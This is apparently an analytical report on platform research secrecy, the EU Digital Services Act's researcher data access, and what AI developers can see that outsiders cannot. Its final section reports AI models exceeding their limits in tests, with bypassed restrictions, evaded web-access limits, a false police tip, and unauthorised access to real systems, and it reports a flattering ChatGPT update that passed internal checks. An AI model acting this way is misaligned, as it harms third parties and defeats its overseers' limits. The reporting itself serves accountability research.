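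The rejected research proposals in the documents released in October 2026 give the whistleblowers some independent support. In the Tennessee trial, a former Facebook safety executive testified that the company's definition of problematic use suffered from a lack of data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*. The testimony does not show that lawyers caused that lack.

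The leak was probably one cause of the restrictions. The rules changed within weeks, and Savage says managers told researchers that the censorship would protect them from being part of future leaks. She feared that her own testimony would lead to further restrictions on her former colleagues. But states and families were also preparing or filing lawsuits in the following years, and a lawyer worried about discovery would have imposed many of the same rules even if Haugen had leaked nothing.

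### Why a company might prefer not to know

A simple model illustrates how leaks can reduce research. Suppose a company runs a study only if its value to the company is greater than the chance that the results will leak multiplied by the cost of exposure, including fines, lawsuits and lost users. The figures below are invented.

| Study | Value to company | Cost if exposed | Expected cost at 1% chance | Expected cost at 10% chance |
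|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new button confuse users? | $1m | $1m | $0.01m | $0.1m |
| Which posts make teenage girls feel worse? | $2m | $50m | $0.5m | $5m |
| How many under-13s receive sexual messages? | $0.5m | $200m | $2m | $20m |

When the chance of exposure is 1%, the company studies the button and the teenage girls, but a study of under-13s isn't worthwhile. After a big leak, its managers raise their estimate of that chance to 10%. They keep testing buttons but cancel the study of girls, because its expected cost is now $5 million and its value is only $2 million. Leaks therefore discourage the research that matters most to the public, because the worst possible findings would cost the company the most if exposed.

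The company can also try to make exposure less likely or less expensive. If letting only a few people read the study of girls reduces the chance of a leak to 3%, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million and the study can go ahead. Some of the secrecy Sattizahn describes may therefore have allowed projects to continue, although fewer colleagues could learn from them. Softer wording in reports would make exposure less expensive, but it could mislead the people who have to fix the problem.

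Leaks can also make research more valuable. A company under pressure from Congress needs to know which of its safety features work. If this need raised the value of the study of girls from $2 million to $6 million, the company would run it even with a 10% chance of exposure. Savage says Instagram made educating parents a priority only after Haugen's disclosure. The model therefore cannot predict whether a leak will reduce the total amount of research.

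A legal duty to do the research would change the calculation. Suppose the company faces a $10 million fine for failing to study how posts affect girls, with a 50% chance of being caught. Skipping the study would then have an expected cost of $5 million. Running it would have an expected net cost of $3 million, since the expected cost of exposure is $5 million and the study is worth $2 million, so the company would run it. The fine for skipping the study of under-13s would have to exceed $39 million to have the same effect.

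If the company also had to publish the results, it could no longer hope to keep them secret. But publication might cost much less than a leak, because some of the damage from a leak comes from having hidden the result. If publishing the study of girls cost $6 million instead of $50 million, the net cost would be $4 million, still less than the expected fine.

Such a duty would not work if the company could choose a survey too small to find anything. The law would have to specify the questions and the sample size, or let someone independent approve the design.

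Current US law sometimes gives a company a reason not to count its underage users, even if no employee ever leaks anything. According to the senators' letter, Meta's lawyers wanted to avoid "actual knowledge" that children were using its products. Savage says that if the company acknowledged its underage users, it would have to remove them.

### The case for keeping research internal

On 25 August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its user research. He said a famous leak had shown him the danger that such work would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. In a November 2021 internal message that Sattizahn quotes, Zuckerberg similarly described Haugen's material as work taken out of context and "used to construct a false narrative".

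The analyst had good reason to worry, because critics had misread both the "one in three" figure and the company's figures on hate speech. A researcher who expects a rough slide to reach the newspapers may also write less frankly, which would make the slide less useful to colleagues.

However, some of the worst mistakes began inside the company, including the title of the "one in three" slide and the inflated figures that Béjar first received. Outsiders such as NPR's journalists and Giglietto caught errors that Facebook had missed or not mentioned. Keeping research internal limits who can correct it as well as who can misuse it.

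Withholding research also harms people who could have used the results. Many parents in Savage's research did not know that their children were talking to strangers in VR. The senators' letter cites an internal survey in which only 2% of parents had turned on Instagram's supervision tools. Meta was presenting such tools to Congress and the public as a way to keep teenagers safe. If Meta had published the survey, legislators could have seen that the tools were doing little for most families.

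Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the technology industry with asbestos companies, which were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers, and with Exxon, which accurately predicted global warming in the late 1970s. Secrecy in those industries contributed to decades of delay. The comparison is only partly fair to Meta, because most of its known findings on mental health are much less certain than the link between asbestos and lung disease. However, that uncertainty makes it more important for other researchers to check the findings.

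The analyst's objection applies most strongly to publishing slides without explanation. Sattizahn suggests a public repository of Meta's research reports, with personal details and trade secrets removed. If Meta included the methods and left out staff comments, readers would have the context the leaked slides lacked, and employees could still argue in private.

### What followed the 2021 leak

The main defence of leaks is that they led to action which years of outside research had not. Senator Blumenthal told the 2025 hearing that the states had won their case against the tobacco industry because its own documents showed it was lying. He and Senator Blackburn wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to design their products to prevent and reduce harm to children. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 but had not become law by the hearing. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working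 the Refs* reports that the US surgeon general called for warning labels on social media in 2024, and mentions moves in several states to regulate children's use.

The lawsuits had larger effects. Rachel Lanier, a lawyer for the plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, called it the first social media addiction case that an American jury had decided (*Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, 2026). Meta appealed the verdict in July 2026 (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, attributed Meta's settlement with the states partly to "devastating evidence that was emerging in the trial" (quoted in Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026).

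Haugen deserves only part of the credit for this. Blumenthal and Blackburn had asked Facebook for its research before the first *Journal* story appeared, and parents who had lost children campaigned for years. Most of the evidence at the trials came from discovery, although her documents had helped the lawyers know what to ask for.

The leak probably did more good than harm, even if it caused most of the restrictions Sattizahn and Savage describe. The public loses from a cancelled study only if the company would have acted on it or the results would eventually have come out. Facebook did sometimes act on its research, as when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, so the public did lose something. But by 2021 it had also delayed or rejected several changes its researchers recommended and had published few of their unfavourable findings.

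Another leak might not do as much good. Much of the benefit in 2021 came from learning that the research existed, which is now public knowledge. If Sattizahn is right, the next person to copy Meta's files will find fewer unwelcome results and more reports that lawyers have edited. After the 2025 hearing, Senator Chris Coons called for new transparency laws (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws*, 2025). He co-leads a bill that would let independent researchers study platforms without waiting for a whistleblower, as European Union law already does to some extent.

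## What structured access would have revealed

The European law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), applies its toughest rules to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, use each month. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the list of these services grew in August 2026 to include Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT. Article 40 lets outside researchers request these companies' internal data. This is structured access, meaning that approved outsiders can get data under standing rules instead of through a one-off leak. In principle, it would have covered several of the findings in Haugen's documents, but by September 2026 no researcher had been approved to use it.

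### How a researcher applies

Under Article 40, researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts by public accounts. For data that only the company holds, they apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of this work because Meta, TikTok and most other very large platforms have their EU base there.

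Coimisiún na Meán's guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists what applicants for internal data must show. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also explain why they need the particular data and time period. The research has to concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections or children, or the steps companies take against those risks. Applicants must promise to publish their results free of charge within a reasonable time. An American academic could qualify, but only to study risks in the EU, and a freelance journalist normally could not.

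The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the platform's home country always decides. That coordinator has 80 working days, which it can extend, to send the company a formal request for the data or tell the researchers why it won't. The company can object that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Its commercial interests can justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal.

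If the coordinator rejects the objection, the company can ask for mediation at its own expense. It has five working days to ask, the two sides have 20 to agree on a mediator, and the mediation can last 40. Added to the original 80, that makes 145 working days, or nearly seven months, not counting the company's first objection. Either side can also go to court.

After approving an application, a coordinator publishes a summary on a public portal. The company must give the researchers codebooks, records of changes and anything else they need to understand the data. Most of the leaked slides came without such material.

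### Which records the rules cover

The preamble to the delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request, such as each user's history of what they saw and did, the data behind recommendations, records of moderated content, and tests of new features, "including the results of A/B tests".

Internal surveys are not on the list, but they may still qualify. The list only gives examples, and the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reads the route as covering even internal documentation. However, the law doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by treating the word as meaning anonymised, predefined sets of numbers. A table of survey answers would probably count even under that definition, but a slide deck in which staff explained the answers might not.

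Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, and applicants can request data the catalogues leave out. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described the catalogues in a talk as underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

### No approvals by September 2026

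The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Coordinators had still not approved any applications when Weller spoke on 16 September, and by then all 49 had passed the normal limit of 80 working days.

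The number of applications that coordinators had refused is less clear. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe the best-documented refusal in *If at first you don’t succeed*. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for some public posts that TikTok's research tool did not supply reliably, and for internal material such as reported content and moderation guidelines. They applied on the day the portal opened. Ireland's coordinator turned them down in February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. They had not proved their university affiliation, because their documents were in a language the Irish authority does not accept.

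Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves for the failed application. They had prepared it like a grant proposal, but it was a legal procedure with a much higher burden of proof. However, two of the team had taken part in a pilot of the process and the application still failed on five counts, so most academics would probably fail too.

### The leaked findings under these rules

Suppose the DSA had applied from 2019 to 2021 and worked as written, and Facebook had still run the same studies. Besides giving vetted researchers access, platforms must give regulators the data they need to check compliance, as Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission explains. Platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these reports legalistic, lengthy and often hard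 to understand. The table gives a judgement of what each route would have produced.

| Leaked finding | Vetted researchers | Regulator's demand | Yearly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of teenagers | Possibly, if survey answers count as data | Yes, if it asked | Unlikely |
| Project Daisy (hidden like counts) | Yes | Yes, if it asked | Unlikely |
| Project Mercury pilot (a week off Facebook) | Unlikely | Only through a broad request for well-being research | Unlikely |
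| Tests of feed ranking | Yes | Yes, if it asked | Possibly some |
| Share of hate speech removed | Yes, by making their own estimate | Yes, if it asked | Possibly |
| Cross-check | Partly | Yes, if it asked | Probably |

Daisy and the ranking tests are the easiest cases. Outsiders knew about the Daisy test, so a researcher could have requested its full results, including those for teenage girls. Researchers could also have requested every test in a given year that measured social comparison. That would have been better than a leak, because they would have seen the tests that found nothing as well as those that found harm.

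Mercury would have been much harder to find, because it was not a test of a new feature and outsiders did not know it existed. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies worry that researchers will go on "fishing expeditions". Researchers reply that nobody can precisely describe the evidence for a risk they have not yet discovered. Haugen could browse Facebook's internal network until she found something important, whereas an applicant has to justify each dataset in advance. A regulator could get around this by demanding a list of all the company's research on a subject.

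Geography would have been another obstacle. The "one in three teen girls" slide came from a survey of six countries, none of them in the EU. A researcher could reasonably have argued that answers from Brazil or Japan helped explain risks to European teenagers, but Facebook could have contested this. The planned test of limits on reshares raises the same problem, since it was aimed at countries with a high risk of violence.

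Researchers with a sample of what users saw and a record of what Facebook removed could have labelled the posts themselves and calculated the share of hate speech removed, without the company's internal estimate. An auditor might have found that estimate, but only by asking how much hate speech the company missed. An auditor who just checked the published figures against Facebook's own definitions could have approved them.

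An auditor would have had a better chance of discovering cross-check, because anyone who examined a sample of enforcement decisions would probably have noticed how long some users' posts stayed up. Vetted researchers could have studied those delays, but a coordinator might have withheld the names of the protected users because the list is personal data.

### What managers knew and what nobody studied

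The leaks also contained records of decisions, which Article 40 was not designed to provide. A record of changes to the feed would show that Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions in September 2020, but not that the company had rejected a similar proposal the year before, or why Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the limits on reshares.

A regulator can go further, because a DSA investigation can include interviews and access to a company's systems. But its staff have to suspect something before they can ask the right question, and the public may never see the answers. So the public is still most likely to learn what managers knew through leaks and lawsuits.

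No form of data access can produce the results of a study that the company never ran. Under the delegated act, a company may validly decline a request for data because the data do not exist. Sattizahn says that Meta removed questions about emotional harm from his virtual reality surveys. If a vetted researcher later asked for the answers, Meta could truthfully reply that it had none. The rules also do not let researchers order a company to run an experiment.

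Outside researchers could fill some of the gaps themselves. A university could survey 5,000 European teenagers several times over a year and, with their consent, request the records of what each had seen on Instagram. Facebook's 2020 survey on social comparison similarly linked answers to usage records. Repeating the survey would help show whether the content or the unhappiness came first.

### What users see and what researchers get

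The route for public data has been in use for longer. Platforms mostly provide this data through research interfaces, which let approved users search for posts and download information about them. According to Bruns, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The Commission has since fined X €120 million, partly over researchers' access. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that the decision also bars platforms from rejecting applicants for public data solely because they have no institutional affiliation.

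Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how much of the content users see is available through these research interfaces. They created a fictional account on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election, and used both mainly to view political posts. In over 200 hours of scrolling, they recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts, along with all the data the platforms sent to the browser. They then looked for the same posts through the research interfaces.

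Researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For the retrieved posts, TikTok's interface supplied 17% of the data fields that a browser receives, and Instagram's supplied 42%.

The 50% figure for Instagram is out of date. It reflects a rule that limited full access to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts. Meta has since lowered the threshold twice, and the current minimum of 100 followers would exclude only about 2.5%. The percentages for data fields probably overstate the loss, since many of the fields must be technical details of no interest to researchers. But judging by their names, some of the missing fields record whether the platform had attached a fact-check or limited a post's distribution. Researchers would need those to study whether such measures work.

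Deleted posts are a more serious gap. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts had disappeared, including 46% of the political posts and 21% of the rest. Some of the missing posts had been played more than a million times. Both companies require researchers to delete their own copies of posts that are no longer available, so a study of election misinformation could lose much of its evidence within weeks. Neither interface covers live broadcasts or Instagram's short-lived Stories, and TikTok's leaves out all posts by users under 18.

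Bekavac and Mayer used only one account per platform, so they could not measure what the average user's feed would lose, and political posts during an election may be unusually likely to disappear. But their method works without the companies' help, and a regulator could repeat it with hundreds of accounts. The route for internal data could eventually solve the problem of deleted posts. Its rules mention archives of moderated content, and companies cannot make researchers delete data unless the coordinator's request includes that condition.

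### Measuring harm from inside and outside

*Social Media Harm Abatement* proposes another kind of access, which American courts could order or companies could accept in a settlement. Monitors would measure harm to children using both the company's data and independent surveys. Company measures respond quickly to changes in the product, while surveys are slower and more subjective but capture upsetting experiences that the company's rules allow. Facebook once reported that 0.08% of content views were of material that broke its bullying rules, while 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds in an internal survey reported bullying within a week.

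The University of Southern California's Neely Center has already run surveys with questions that platforms had used internally, and people can use the results to compare platforms. Under the proposal, courts could also require companies to share experiments, and monitors would track early signs of later health problems.

Suppose a court ordered Instagram to test stricter limits on messages from strangers, using a randomly chosen half of its teenage users. The company would use its logs to report changes in messages and blocking, and an independent survey firm would ask teenagers in both groups whether they had received an unwanted advance in the past week. The firm would need to survey about 4,100 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 13% to 11%. If the logs showed a big improvement but the teenagers reported none, the monitors would know that the discrepancy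 needed explaining. The court order would also make the company run a study it might prefer to avoid, which Article 40 cannot do.

A settlement has a legal advantage in the United States, where courts have provisionally blocked some state laws that required platforms to report on moderation or assess risks to children's privacy. In their settlement, tobacco companies accepted marketing limits similar to ones that courts had struck down when states imposed them by law. But the two sides negotiate a settlement with little input from outside experts. Some critics say that a settlement with opioid distributors made it harder to supply medicines for treating addiction.

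Meta's 2026 settlement, whose auditor only checks compliance, did not go as far as this proposal. Matthew Lawrence, the law professor who criticised the settlement, co-wrote the proposal.

Congress has considered something closer to the European system. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which Senator Coons co-leads, dates from 2021 but had not passed by September 2025. It would have the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, review proposals from researchers who want platform data.

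### Privacy, cost and company control

A record of everything someone has watched can reveal their politics, health or sexuality. Research access has also been abused before, as when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. The delegated act therefore lets coordinators require researchers to work inside a secure system that logs what they do and prevents them from taking the data out.

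Some of the most useful material is not personal. Daisy's main results were averages across thousands of people, and Facebook could have published them with almost no risk to anyone's privacy. This is a better answer to platforms that call their data too sensitive for researchers than Weller's point that they regularly sell data to paying customers. Selling data is inconsistent with that claim, but it does not make the data less sensitive.

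Strict security also makes research harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that contracts would prevent teams from showing their data to anyone else, including peer reviewers. Independent reviewers could work inside the same secure system if coordinators allowed it.

Applying is expensive for universities, because each application needs help from lawyers, data protection officers and security specialists, and a team that wants to compare three platforms has to apply three times. This favours rich universities. Weak applications also delay other applicants, because one Irish authority handles most applications. Coordinators are now writing shared guidance, and GESIS advises applicants, which should reduce avoidable mistakes. Companies have costs too, but handing over the results of a finished test should cost far less than running it did.

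Company control is the hardest problem to solve, because platform staff still extract the data. A vetted researcher could receive a faulty dataset, as the academics in Social Science One did. Codebooks and records of changes make errors easier to spot, but the company produces those too. Giglietto found the 2021 error by comparing two sets of figures. Regulators could make such checks routine by recording what a few hundred test accounts see, then asking the platform for its own records of the same accounts.

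## What AI developers know that outsiders cannot measure

AI developers hold records much like Meta's. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep logs of how people use their products, test changes and decide which results to publish. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot directly, which outsiders could never do with a news feed. But outsiders still can't see how other people use the chatbot, what has gone wrong inside the company or how unreleased models behave.

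### What outsiders can test

Researchers needed teenage girls' feeds to find out what Instagram showed the girls, but they can find out how a chatbot answers a girl who wants to stop eating by pretending to be her. They can repeat the conversation a hundred times with different ages and wordings. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. Anyone with suitable computers can run such an open-weight model, examine its inner workings and retrain it. Facebook never gave outsiders anything comparable for its ranking system.

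Researchers who pose as users can't tell how many real people get the same answers, a limit that also applied to the test accounts Facebook's researchers set up. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of record that only the companies have: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to shape a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. Outsiders also lack records of training runs, and they can't query a model that a company uses only internally.

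AI developers' internal tests can be better than public ones. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build public safety tests, found that companies often update their own tests using user logs and the results of red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Companies rarely describe these methods publicly. An outsider working from a fixed list of questions could easily miss a failure that the company noticed in recent user conversations.

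Developers can't see everything either. Many businesses build products on top of a model and add their own instructions and safeguards. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing individuals, covered people who used the company's own app but not its business customers. Publishing a model's weights makes the model easier to study, but it also makes its use harder for anyone to measure, because the developer has no logs when someone downloads the model and runs it at home.

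### How many ChatGPT users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users in a given week whose conversations showed signs of serious distress or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. No outsider could have produced these estimates. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Zeff's *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), so even tiny percentages represent a lot of people.

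| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Fall in bad answers, automated test | Fall in bad answers, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 94% | 42% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 89% | 39% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to almost 3 million a week.

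OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change these estimates a lot. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis, and the software catches them all but wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would report 0.07%, and five of every seven people it flagged would be false alarms. The software could also miss people who hide their symptoms or describe them in unusual ways. OpenAI did not include either error rate in its post, so readers can't correct for these errors.

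A weekly figure also leaves the yearly total very uncertain. The total would be 1.2 million people if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and more than 62 million if nobody appeared twice. The company could narrow this range by counting accounts in its logs over a longer period.

The last two columns of the table concern an update to ChatGPT's default model that OpenAI deployed on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The automated column is calculated from the scores OpenAI published for hard test conversations. On the psychosis and mania test, for example, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, so the share of bad ones fell from 73% to 8%. The clinicians found smaller improvements, especially for emotional reliance. They compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated comparison was with the previous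 GPT-5, which may explain part of the difference. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

These tests use conversations chosen to be difficult, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT answered badly in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that the update had cut bad answers in real conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%, but it did not give the starting rate, which readers would need to judge the remaining danger. If the rate fell from 20% to 7%, and each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, about 84,000 people a week would still get a bad answer. If it fell from 2% to 0.7%, the number would be about 8,400.

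Even perfect estimates would not show whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal. With so many users, some will be in crisis whatever the chatbot does, and some may turn to it because they are in crisis. Instagram's survey of bad experiences had the same limitation.

### Checking from outside

Outsiders have studied the same subjects with simulated users, surveys and donated conversations. In 2025, Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and colleagues tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of 30 questions, and the researchers put each question 100 times to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, collecting 9,000 answers. The chatbots did not directly answer the riskiest questions, but they were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk.

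This kind of test works well for common failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 suicidal conversations, a team that simulates 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of seeing at least one such answer, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. By OpenAI's estimates, a failure that rare could still affect 1,200 people a week. Tests that ask a single question also miss problems that build up over a long conversation. OpenAI says it tests for those separately, using scenarios based on real life.

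Surveys can measure how many people turn to chatbots for help. In another 2025 study, McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about 13% had used AI chatbots for mental health advice. Over 90% of those users found the advice helpful. OpenAI's percentages do not include this information. But a survey is a poor way to check the figure for suicidal planning, because among 10,000 ChatGPT users, only about 15 would be expected to have had such a conversation in the past week, and some of them would not admit it.

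Donated conversations come closest to the company's own data. For WildChat, published in 2024, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they typed, and collected a million conversations with more than 2.5 million exchanges. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. At that rate, WildChat would include about 1,250 such messages, enough for a serious study of how the chatbot responded. But people who know researchers will read their messages probably confide less. WildChat's users were also not a random sample of ChatGPT's, so the collection can't confirm or refute the company's percentages.

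Outsiders can study how chatbots respond to distress and ask users what they think of the help they get, but they can't tell how often the worst conversations happen across the whole service. Vetted researchers in the EU may eventually be able to request some records of these conversations, although ChatGPT's listing as a search engine may not cover private conversations about suicide.

### The model that passed its tests

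In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The updated model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened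 the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI then ran its usual tests. The model did well on prepared sets of questions, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

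The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users found the problem quickly without access to internal data. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. But only OpenAI could explain what had changed in training or reveal that its testers had had doubts. Outsiders could no longer run new tests on the faulty version after OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT.

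Outside experiments suggest the A/B test was likely to miss the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng of Stanford and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. If ordinary ChatGPT users respond similarly, a company that compares versions by user approval will rate the harmful one higher.

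Facebook's ranking formula, which rewarded angry comments and reactions, had a similar flaw. Both companies had precise measurements of the wrong thing. OpenAI found out within days, probably because the flattery was obvious in a single conversation. A slower effect, such as users seeing less of their friends, would have been much harder for outsiders to notice and might not have appeared in OpenAI's usage figures either.

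### Incidents inside the company

Developers also know of actions their models took during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing restrictions to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

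In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms.

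The model sent the tip on 18 July 2026. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (8 October by Anthropic's account), according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, 72 passed before the company knew, so the larger failure was in monitoring, and faster reporting alone would have made little difference.

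After Anthropic contacted the police, they found the tip in their records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They could not have known that an AI model had written it. Other organisations may have similar records without realising it. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations it contacted, so reporters can't easily ask them whether they agree with the company that the cases had minimal impact.

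An earlier episode shows that a developer can miss incidents in its own files. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A contractor's test was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was not. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, a research group that assesses AI models.

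The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Claude was reviewing Claude's behaviour, so it could have overlooked misconduct that a human or another developer's model would have recognised. The company could check for this by giving outside reviewers a random sample of the 9.2 million transcripts.

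The January incident had been in the company's records for about seven months when an outsider's request led to its discovery, much as Giglietto's questions led Facebook to admit the error in its data. Outside access can therefore help before the outsider has read anything, because staff have to find out what the company has on record.

Outsiders can also catch incidents if they run the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The institute ran the exercise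 with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The institute published its findings in August, more than two months before Anthropic published its analysis.

Companies differ in what they disclose. OpenAI released six reports of concerning model behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune. Bot Mutiny says that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites in May, and that Google did not disclose this until a newspaper asked about it. Google says the model stopped each time. Counting such reports is a bad way to compare companies' safety, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than a company that searches none. Facebook's proactive rate had a similar flaw, since it left out whatever the company had failed to find.

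### What companies and universities publish

Strauss and colleagues examined how much published research deals with AI systems already in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The team then searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and errors that could lead to lawsuits.

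Only 4% of company papers covered these subjects. The companies published mostly on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives discourage companies from studying harm caused by their own products.

That may well be true, but the universities' figure was only 6%. Academics have no product to protect, so the small gap suggests that much of the neglect has other causes, such as lack of data or academic fashion. The 4% figure probably understates what companies have disclosed about risks, because searching abstracts would miss some relevant work and the count excluded system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. However, system cards are also mostly about tests before release.

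Company research has disproportionate influence. After dividing credit among co-authors, Strauss and colleagues counted 1,527 company papers with 119,845 citations, about 78 each, compared with about 22 for each university paper. If companies avoid a subject, other researchers may be less likely to take it up.

More recent counts suggest that companies now contribute a smaller share of the literature. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding had fallen by 14% since 2020, even as other researchers engaged with them more. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline at five major conferences since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Since 2018, though, papers with industry authors have documented their methods better than purely academic ones, perhaps because the companies' remaining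 papers resemble academic research.

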